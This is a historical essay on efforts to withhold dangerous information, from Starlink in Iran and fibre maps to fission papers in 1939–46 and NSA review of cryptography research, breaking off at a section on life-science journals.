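SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Iran used Starlink in attacks on US forces, Washington Post reports* (2026). The Defense Department said it was "not aware" of a report to Hegseth's office on the subject. The accounts identify no attack that depended on Starlink and do not report whether SpaceX cut off the terminals. Iran probably had other ways to send orders, so Starlink may have made its attacks easier without being necessary for them.

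SpaceX has no licence to operate in Iran, but Musk has said Starlink is active there. The Biden administration asked SpaceX to switch it on there, and the Trump administration asked Musk to ensure internet access for anti-government protesters. After Iran cut public internet access during the protests of January 2026, the US government smuggled in thousands of terminals. The Biden administration had also asked SpaceX to disable service to keep Iranian-backed militias in Yemen and Lebanon from using it.

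The list of approved terminals that had worked in Ukraine earlier that year would be dangerous in Iran, because it needs legitimate users to identify themselves and Iranian protesters hide their terminals from the state. If SpaceX blocked the whole country, it would cut off both the protesters and the army. It could look for suspicious terminals individually, for example by their movement or how close they are to a known base, but a soldier using a dish in an apartment looks much like any other customer.

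The Post also reported that the American military had broken the rules of its Starshield plan. In early March Musk learned that the military was using Starshield to fly one-way attack drones while paying for a cheaper plan meant for ground operations. SpaceX could evidently detect the mismatch, at least after the fact.

### Russian phones on Ukrainian networks

Ukraine's mobile operators had used a simpler limit in the first days of the 2022 invasion, when they blocked Russian and Belarusian phones from roaming, which lets a phone connect to a foreign network. Each SIM card carries an identification number that begins with a country code, 250 for Russia and 257 for Belarus, so a network can refuse every SIM with either code. Russian soldiers who had brought their phones could then not call home or use mobile data over a Ukrainian network.

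Ukraine's State Special Communications Service announced the roaming block as a step by the operators, but martial law already let the state give them binding instructions. Because the operators had no reason to resist and the state had strong reasons to insist, their consent is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a government request in peacetime. The block was particularly awkward for Kyivstar, the largest operator, because its parent company, Veon, also owned the Russian operator Beeline until 2023. Kyivstar was therefore refusing service to customers of another company in its own group.

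Russian soldiers easily got around the block by taking phones and SIM cards from civilians, but this partly helped Ukraine, whose intelligence services listened to the calls. Operators could also still detect the phones they blocked, because a phone must identify itself before a network can refuse it. Ukrainian travellers and residents who still relied on Russian SIM cards lost service too, but most could buy a local one.

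### Outage reports and the fibre map

Telecom companies also hold information about their networks that an attacker could use to choose a target. Since 1992 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, had required telephone companies to report large outages. The reports were public and typically explained which equipment had failed, how many customers had lost service and for how long.

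In 2004 the FCC extended the duty to report outages to mobile, cable and satellite companies and made the reports, which had been public, confidential. The old rule covered failures that affected at least 30,000 customers for 30 minutes. The new rule generally set the threshold at 900,000 user-minutes, the product of those two numbers, so a 90-minute failure that cut off 10,000 users now had to be reported too.

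The Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks of September 2001, had pressed for confidentiality, arguing that details that help engineers repair weak points would also help an enemy exploit them. Phone companies agreed, partly for a commercial reason: confidentiality would stop customers and rivals from using the reports to compare their reliability. The FCC required confidentiality by regulation, so the companies were not withholding the reports voluntarily. The rule has no end date. State regulators did not get general access to the reports until 2022, and the public still has to file a request and overcome a presumption of secrecy.

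A year before the FCC's decision, officials and companies had to deal with a student who held similar information. Sean Gorman, a doctoral candidate at George Mason University in Virginia, had used publicly available material to map the fibre-optic cables that connect American businesses. He could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which cables served it, and he used mathematical methods to find the links whose loss would do the most damage. Each source revealed little on its own, but combining them made the information dangerous.

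Laura Blumenfeld described the reaction in the Washington Post in July 2003. Financial executives who saw a demonstration suggested that Gorman should not leave the building with his laptop. Richard Clarke, who had recently stepped down as White House cybersecurity adviser, said that Gorman should turn in the thesis for a grade and that he and his professor should then burn it. A Homeland Security official praised the work as long as Gorman left out the details. No law plainly allowed anyone to seize a thesis built from public sources, so those who objected to releasing the details relied on persuasion. The university kept the sensitive findings private, and the Post agreed, at the university's insistence, not to print them.

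Gorman completed his doctorate and published a book on network security in 2005, without the detailed map. This kept his map out of circulation, but his sources were still available, so a patient attacker could have repeated the work. In 2015 a team led by the computer scientists Ramakrishnan Durairajan and Paul Barford did something similar in *InterTubes*, using public records to map the long-distance fibre cables of the United States. They found that about nine-tenths of the conduits carried cables from at least two providers. Homeland Security, whose official had wanted Gorman's details withheld, supported the project and helped make its data available to other researchers.

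## Physics journals and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1946

Officials and bankers wanted Gorman's fibre map kept private, but in 1939 the pressure on physicists to withhold results came from another physicist, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany and had neither a job nor a home. Since 1933 he had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions, in which a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) strikes a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike more nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart (1976) reconstructed the episode from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*, and found that leading British physicists thought Szilard's reaction unworkable, which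 it was at the time, and that scientific secrecy was alien to them.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that physicists in Europe had discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

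On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a fission group in Paris, that a chain reaction might make extremely dangerous bombs possible. He said he would cable if scientists in New York agreed to withhold their results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris that he was working on fission too, but did not mention secrecy. This gave the French good reason to think that Fermi would publish first if they waited. When no cable came for weeks, they assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of withholding results. In mid-March they reported in the journal *Nature* that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

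### What the neutron count meant

The next question was how many neutrons each fission releases. A chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one neutron from each split nucleus splits another. The rest escape or end up in nuclei that do not split. Suppose four neutrons in ten split another nucleus. If each fission releases two neutrons, every generation of fissions is 0.8 times as large as the one before, and the reaction dies out. If each releases 3.5, every generation is 1.4 times as large, and after ten generations there are about 29 times as many fissions. Knowing the number helps a reader judge whether a reactor or a bomb is worth attempting, though it does not show how to build either.

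Fermi and Szilard's experiments at Columbia suggested about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The Americans wanted to withhold this number, but the French soon published their own estimate of between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so a chain reaction was more feasible than the American estimate suggested, though less feasible than the French one did.

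### Paris declines

The Columbia group sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing. Then the French note appeared. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep, but Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons.

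On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and friend of one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

The plan won wide support within days. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A Washington group that had also detected neutrons from uranium promised to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he still drafted a letter asking his institute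 in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing.

Joliot-Curie's team refused for several reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The team also needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, and they expected copies of private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

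A mistake in the press added to their doubts. Science Service, an American news agency, had wrongly announced that the Washington group had already reported the French discovery. The Washington group had found a different kind of neutron, which emerges seconds after a nucleus splits. The French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained the error, and Joliot-Curie replied, "My opinion is to publish now." The Smyth Report (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*), the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributed his refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Since he still refused after Szilard's correction, his other reasons probably mattered more.

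*Nature* printed the French count on 22 April, and the Columbia papers also went ahead. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign and concluded that the French paper had caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). The French count probably affected when those programmes started more than whether they started. German chemists had discovered fission, and German physicists could have counted the neutrons themselves, although Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were then running such experiments.

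### Breit's committee, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publishing, because they had not yet made their names. At a meeting in April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen replied that the scientists could censor themselves as they thought necessary.

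Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper on how a reactor might work, and had persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was in proof. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper arguing that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would itself split. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. At Szilard's urging, Turner asked the journal to wait.

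Persuading authors one at a time failed when an author did not see the danger. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Neptunium was the first step towards the element Turner had predicted, but McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission weapons. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

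Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already working on a more systematic method. That April he had proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Around the start of June he began writing to journal editors on his own initiative. Editors who were unsure whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, directly or through the chairman of the council's new Reference Committee. Breit usually circulated it to a six-member subcommittee on uranium and told the editor the result. The committee released harmless papers and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Cryptographers later tried a similar voluntary scheme with the National Security Agency.

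Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Withholding a paper would therefore delay publication but should not deprive its author of credit for a discovery. The war also made some physicists more willing to accept the plan. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

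Unlike Szilard's plan, Breit's also let editors stop a paper even if its author saw no danger in it, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. The earlier hold-outs were no longer an obstacle, because Germany had defeated France and members of the Paris group had escaped to Britain, where fission work was already secret.

No official ordered the arrangement, but the people who decided whether a paper was dangerous were largely the people advising the government on uranium. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the government's uranium committee, sat on Breit's subcommittee from the start. When President Roosevelt had the government committee reorganised in June 1940, five of the subcommittee's six members served on it. The Smyth Report called the arrangement "purely voluntary", and Weart wrote that physicists ran it without government participation, but these accounts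 understate its ties to the government.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that censorship by individuals gave way to censorship by journals, then to secrecy under civilian officials, and by 1943 to military secrecy. The people who set up the early stages expected them to be temporary.

### Eighteen papers and a five-year wait

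No full count exists of the papers that Breit's committee stopped. On 5 March 1946 Tate listed 18 letters and articles that authors had "voluntarily withheld", according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). They included two reports of the discovery of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg and colleagues had submitted in January and March 1941. The *Physical Review* published both in April 1946. The discoverers still received credit, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

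Tate asked Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, whether to stop publication of the papers. Condon replied that more delay would only harm research, but advised him to check with others because of the "spy scare hysteria." Tate then consulted Richard Tolman, who had led the project's declassification committee. Tolman said that the papers belonged to their authors, and that neither the authors nor Tate had a legal obligation to consult anyone. He added that a prudent editor would still ask an expert first, because a paper might breach the Espionage Act.

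Tate had told Tolman that it was probably too late to stop the letters, and that he saw nothing in them beyond what the Smyth Report had already indicated. The April issue included many of the papers. It isn't known whether Tate took Tolman's advice and called the army's declassification office.

Other physicists had less freedom. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to deduce how the bomb worked and publish the result, but the War Department objected. In August 1946, the Atomic Energy Act put nuclear weapons information under legal control.

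### The graphite result

The most disputed effect of the secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns, low enough to suggest that graphite might work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had agonised over the 1939 papers, then asked him to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

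In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg and put the neutron absorption figure for pure carbon at 7.5, give or take one. Another German physicist had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German programme came to depend on Norwegian heavy water, a rare form of water. Allied bombing and sabotage repeatedly interrupted the supply. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, says that Bothe's experiment had "profound consequences". Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

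Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute that a German blunder decided the matter. They recalculated the wartime measurements and found that both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi's 3.0 is close to the modern value of about 3.15, but they consider it almost certainly a lucky error. American physicists got 4.9 when they repeated the measurement in 1942.

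On this account, Germany's greater problem was its graphite. Bothe's graphite contained about seven boron atoms per million, more than any graphite Fermi considered, and boron strongly absorbs neutrons. American manufacturers made graphite from petroleum coke, and in the winter of 1941–42 the project's physicists learned of an unusually pure supply in Pennsylvania. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of every kind.

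Fermi's figure might have made the Germans doubt Bothe's result and look for impurities sooner. But Werner Heisenberg had already predicted 3.0 from theory in 1939, and Wilhelm Hanle found the boron within months of Bothe's test. In February 1942 the German army's review acknowledged the impurities and judged it "practically impossible" to make purer carbon. By then the Germans knew much of what they could have learned from the figure, but they still lacked the coke they needed.

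The case for a larger effect rests on 1940 and early 1941, when the army was less pressed for quick results. After the war a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect the manager meant graphite heated to drive off other impurities, a process that does not remove boron. A former student of Bothe calculated in 1980 that a reactor could have run on Bothe's graphite, but Park and colleagues say the reactor would have been impractically large.

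Withholding the figure therefore probably made little difference to Germany, although nobody at Columbia could have known that in 1940. Grace similarly concluded that Szilard's campaign as a whole probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that the project ended up far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. The secrecy may also have affected friendly countries. Weart notes that British physicists followed their French colleagues in preferring heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

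### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist and Red Army lieutenant, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Bostrom warned about this kind of backfire.

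Flyorov had a particular reason to notice, because he and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits on its own, without being struck by a neutron. According to JF Ptak Science Books, Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb project, later said that the lack of any American response to this discovery had helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb.

The gap in the journals arose mainly because most American physicists had joined war work and wrote few papers for Breit's committee to stop. Time magazine reported during the war that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research that was not secret. The same item announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, so a foreign reader could learn of the censorship without inferring it from the gap.

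Flyorov's letter is also a weak explanation for the Soviet bomb. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American work shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and its reports raised the Kremlin's interest. Flyorov returned from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia. Some Soviet physicists had made the military case even earlier. Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, written in February 1941, drew its evidence for a chain reaction from recent papers, most of them published abroad. Soviet physicists had therefore learned from what the journals printed before mid-1940 as well as from the gap that followed.

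German physicists had access to the same clue, but there is little sign that they drew Flyorov's conclusion. The German scientists whom the British held at Farm Hall, an English country house, seemed genuinely surprised in August 1945 and at first suspected that the news of Hiroshima was propaganda. Wellerstein (2013), in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, notes that a group of Indian physicists did work out that a bomb project existed.

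### The press code

Journalists could also reveal the project. The United States set up the Office of Censorship in December 1941, with Byron Price as director. The office censored communications that crossed the country's borders, but domestic newspapers and broadcasters followed a voluntary code. The office published long lists of topics to avoid and sometimes tried to stop a story before other papers picked it up. An editor who broke the code faced a stern rebuke but no fine, according to *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013).

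On 28 June 1943 Price asked editors not to mention "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting" or anything equivalent, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Were Leaked* quotes more of the request, which also covered heavy water, cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles) and a list of elements. The list included uranium, but also ytterbium and hafnium, which had no obvious part in a bomb. The office may have added them to avoid drawing attention to uranium. Even so, editors across the country could tell from the request that the subject mattered to the war.

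Newspapers did not always comply with the atomic request. Wellerstein told WQXR, a New York radio station, that a story in some major newspaper broke it in one way or another every couple of weeks. He considers the worst breach to be "Forbidden City", which the Cleveland Press published on 13 March 1944. John Raper, a columnist, wrote it after a holiday in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos, where the army was designing the bomb, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, and identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as its scientific head. He did not mention an atomic bomb, but he repeated local rumours of huge explosions and of a beam that could stop aircraft engines.

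General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the story from spreading further, and the Office of Censorship stopped Time from printing a follow-up. Groves also had Raper investigated and considered getting him drafted to fight in the Pacific, until he learned that the columnist was in his sixties. The code had no formal penalties, but officials could evidently still use other powers against a reporter who ignored it. The Germans and Japanese do not seem to have used the article.

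Most of the project's known leaks did not involve newspapers. Its security staff opened more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Price's office nevertheless got credit for keeping the bomb secret, although Soviet spies had already passed on much of the information. On 9 August 1945, three days after Hiroshima, the New York Times reported that the censorship director had called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*.

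Time reported that the Office of Censorship closed in mid-August 1945, after three years, seven months and 27 days. Its request about atomic information had lasted a little over two years. Only the facts about how to make a bomb stayed on the secret list, and the army took over censoring them.

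## Cryptography papers and the US National Security Agency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen working alone. No such law covered cryptography, the science of making codes, but for decades this hardly mattered because the most advanced American work on codes was done inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own. In the 1970s, banks and other businesses needed to protect the data they sent between computers, and university researchers took up cryptography.

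In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message to a person but only that person can decrypt it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found a practical method, which became known as RSA. Landau sets out the mathematics in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, and it can be shown with small numbers. The recipient picks two secret primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and a second number, 3. To send the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient uses the primes to work out a secret number, 7, raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. An eavesdropper would need to find the primes from their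 product, which is easy for 33, but nobody could then do it for the product of two fifty-digit primes.

Redaction could not have made a cryptography paper of this kind safe, because a competent reader needed only the idea. Mitchel Wallerstein, a consultant to the National Academy of Sciences, described the NSA's fears in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). The agency feared that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or discover that their existing codes were weak. It also feared that published work might expose weaknesses in American codes, which stayed in use for a long time. The NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030, and some machines in service dated from soon after the Second World War.

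### The warning letter and the secrecy orders

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium at Cornell University that included papers from the Stanford and MIT groups. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, wrote to warn that presenting such work might break the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. He gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. The export rules treated even unclassified technical data about ciphers as munitions. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) gives the maximum penalty as a $100,000 fine and two years in prison.

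On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest stopped mailing copies of his paper. Stanford would pay to defend a professor, but its lawyers doubted that it would do the same for a student, so Hellman presented his students' work himself. He told SciLogs (*The Professor vs. the NSA*) that the students stood silently while he asked the audience to treat the words as theirs. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

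The NSA did officially intervene the next year. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin had applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at its Milwaukee campus. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must impose secrecy on an invention if a defence agency asks. Six months after the application, the office told Davida that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents. It did not explain why, how long the secrecy would last or how he could appeal.

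Davida and his chancellor protested, the press took up the story, and the government withdrew the order in June 1978. Officials blamed a "bureaucratic snafu", according to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*. The university had not used the formal procedure for challenging an order. Bremer (1978), in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, credited the withdrawal to other steps by the university's administration.

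Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler. NSA staff disagreed about it, according to an internal history that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). Howard Rosenblum, a senior NSA official, argued that secrecy came too late because so many similar systems were already public. Operations staff wanted the order anyway, and Inman chose to "err on the side of national security". The government lifted the order on 11 October 1978. Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes the NSA's explanation that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived".

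These orders were legal commands, so neither case was voluntary withholding. They also gave the NSA little power over research papers, because an author can publish without applying for a patent. The export rules were broader, but in May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using them to stop private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. Their memorandum did not bind the government, but it made a prosecution look risky.

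### Inman's appeal and the 1981 review system

In March 1979 Inman publicly told the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association that open publication of cryptography research harmed national security, and he asked academics for a dialogue. He also warned that the NSA would seek a law limiting publication if the two sides could not find a satisfactory solution, according to a report by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 1994).

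At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Most of its nine members were mathematicians and computer scientists, and one was the NSA's general counsel. The NSA offered the group a draft law that would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without a licence. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had not sought security clearances, so they could not examine the agency's secret evidence. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

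In early 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial of voluntary prepublication review. The NSA would choose the subjects after consulting the technical societies, and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It could then ask for changes, deletions or a delay, or ask the author not to publish. The agency promised to reply promptly and explain its requests "to the extent feasible".

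An author who disagreed with the NSA could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the panel's advice nor the NSA's requests were binding. Authors could also choose not to submit papers to the NSA, and journals could publish papers despite its objections. The physicists' committee of 1940 had been harder to avoid because journal editors sent it the papers.

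Davida was the group's only dissenter. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. He thought the country was at greater risk from businesses' poor protection against electronic spying. There was some evidence for that risk. Landau reports that in 1972 and 1973 the Soviet Union bought record amounts of American grain with the help of intercepted calls to and from the Agriculture Department. Davida advised the NSA to do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

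### How many papers the NSA reviewed

Wallerstein reported that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, and that both authors settled the matter with the agency. Landau counted 35 papers, also with two challenged. By January 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500, and the NSA would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher withheld work from publication at the NSA's request.

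In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received. If that rate held for the first 500, the agency objected to about 35. That is well above two, but still few enough for most authors to see little downside in submitting.

The scheme seems to have drawn a substantial share of the field's papers, although Pierce quoted the writer James Bamford's view that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Wallerstein estimated that a few dozen researchers worked in the field and published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 submissions in under two years would have been roughly a quarter of its output, or more. But the NSA could not know what researchers who did not submit papers were writing, and they may have been the least willing to accept changes.

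The timing also weakened the review. MIT sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment, so copies were already circulating by the time the agency objected. NSA officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper could get out this way.

Researchers who needed federal money had less freedom to refuse. In 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research, told Adleman it could not fund the cryptographic part of his work because of national security. Inman then telephoned to offer NSA money, and Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his results. After the White House decided that both agencies would fund cryptography, the NSF approved his grant in December. The grant required him to send potentially secret results to the NSF and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and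 negotiated different terms.

### Xerox and Merkle's cipher

The NSA's relationship with Xerox was more awkward. By 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, was working at the company's Palo Alto Research Center in California. His paper "A Software Encryption Function" described two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, and a function called Snefru that could detect whether someone had altered a file. The main American encryption standard, DES, suited special-purpose hardware and ran slowly as software. Merkle's method ran on an ordinary workstation at four to eight megabits per second. Khufu also accepted keys of up to 512 bits, compared with 56 for DES. Anyone with a suitable computer could have used strong encryption without buying a special chip.

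Xerox showed the paper to officials when it applied for a licence to export a program. Its executives told the New York Times that the NSA then said it would prefer the company not to publish. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review, but Xerox stood by its account (Markoff, 1989, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*). William Spencer, the company's vice president for research, said that holding the paper back was "a business decision that had nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure".

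John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, gave a different explanation. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989), he wrote that Merkle had telephoned to say that Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. Gilmore's "story" was that a division of Xerox sold a lot to the NSA, and the NSA had threatened to buy elsewhere. This is second-hand, and Xerox denied it. But a company can worry about offending a large customer without being threatened, as the satellite firms' behaviour over Gaza in 2023 suggests. Xerox made the final decision, after at least an informal request from an agency it supplied.

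The restriction failed because Xerox had already distributed the paper. According to Gilmore, it had done so for months, without conditions, before the NSA heard of the paper. One of Merkle's reviewers, unhappy about the restriction, passed a copy to Gilmore, who posted the text on Usenet, a network of discussion groups, on 13 July 1989. It reached more than 8,000 sites around the world.

Gilmore was a hold-out because he sold nothing to the NSA and had made no promise to Xerox. He also offered printed copies for ten dollars each, because the export rules exempted published information that anyone could buy. He could not face criminal charges, and Xerox chose not to sue. Merkle sent the sites a short letter saying he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

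### Research abroad

The two-year trial never formally ended. The review was still running in 1994, according to ACM, and in 1996, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy*. Both reported that the NSA had asked for few changes and that the review had not discouraged academic research in the long run. The review mattered less as the field grew, because the NSA could ask for a pause but could not enforce one among researchers and companies in other countries.

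A secrecy order issued by mistake in 1987 showed how little such American orders could do about foreign research. Shamir, by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had worked with Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat on a way for a smart card to prove its identity without revealing its secret code. They applied for an American patent in July 1986 and lectured on the work that summer in Israel, Europe and the United States. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request. The order required the three Israelis to warn every American who had learned of the research and to report every foreigner who had.

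American computer scientists and a New York Times reporter called the NSA, and within two days the government had rescinded the order. The official reason was that the inventors were not Americans. Shamir publicly thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes, though the agency would not comment. Landau suggested that the NSA helped because it could follow its competitors more easily if they kept sending it their papers, which would make review useful to the agency even when it changed nothing.

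Inman later took a more relaxed view of the 1970s research. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying he would have been interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available, rather than in preventing damage to the NSA's intelligence collection.

### From papers to products

The NSA had other ways to limit strong encryption. It began funding unclassified research, making its first grant in the 1982 financial year. It also advised the State and Commerce Departments on export licences, which affected the products companies sold regardless of what researchers had published. In 1996 most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were still classed as munitions and needed a State Department export licence. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven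 and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

The agency also influenced technical standards. IBM's original design for DES used a 128-bit key, which the 1977 government standard cut to 56 bits. Critics suspected that the NSA had deliberately weakened the cipher, but a review led by Representative Jack Brooks concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. Some of the NSA's suggestions apparently strengthened DES against a form of attack that few people outside the agency knew about. In 1987 Congress made a civilian body responsible for security standards for unclassified government data, with the NSA as adviser. The NSA still designed the digital signature standard that the civilian body proposed in 1991.

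In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced an encrypted phone that used DES. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each keep half of it. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls. Almost all the written comments on the plan opposed it, but the government adopted Clipper in February 1994 as a voluntary standard, and AT&T put the chip in its phone.

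## Life-science journals after the 2001 attacks

Biology had no counterpart to the NSA's review scheme when terrorists attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. Within weeks someone was mailing letters containing anthrax bacteria, and officials began to ask whether research journals were helping people make biological weapons. No law made biological findings secret from the start, the way the Atomic Energy Act did for information about nuclear weapons. The main rule, NSDD-189, was a 1985 directive from President Reagan that required the government to either classify the results of basic research it paid for or let the researchers publish them.

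That choice suited weapons physics better than biology. Officials could classify a weapons project before it began, but most microbiologists worked outside the government, and research that nobody had thought dangerous could produce a worrying result. Researchers in Australia had published such a result shortly before the attacks, having found it by accident while studying how to limit the fertility of mice.

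### Pressure from officials and from authors

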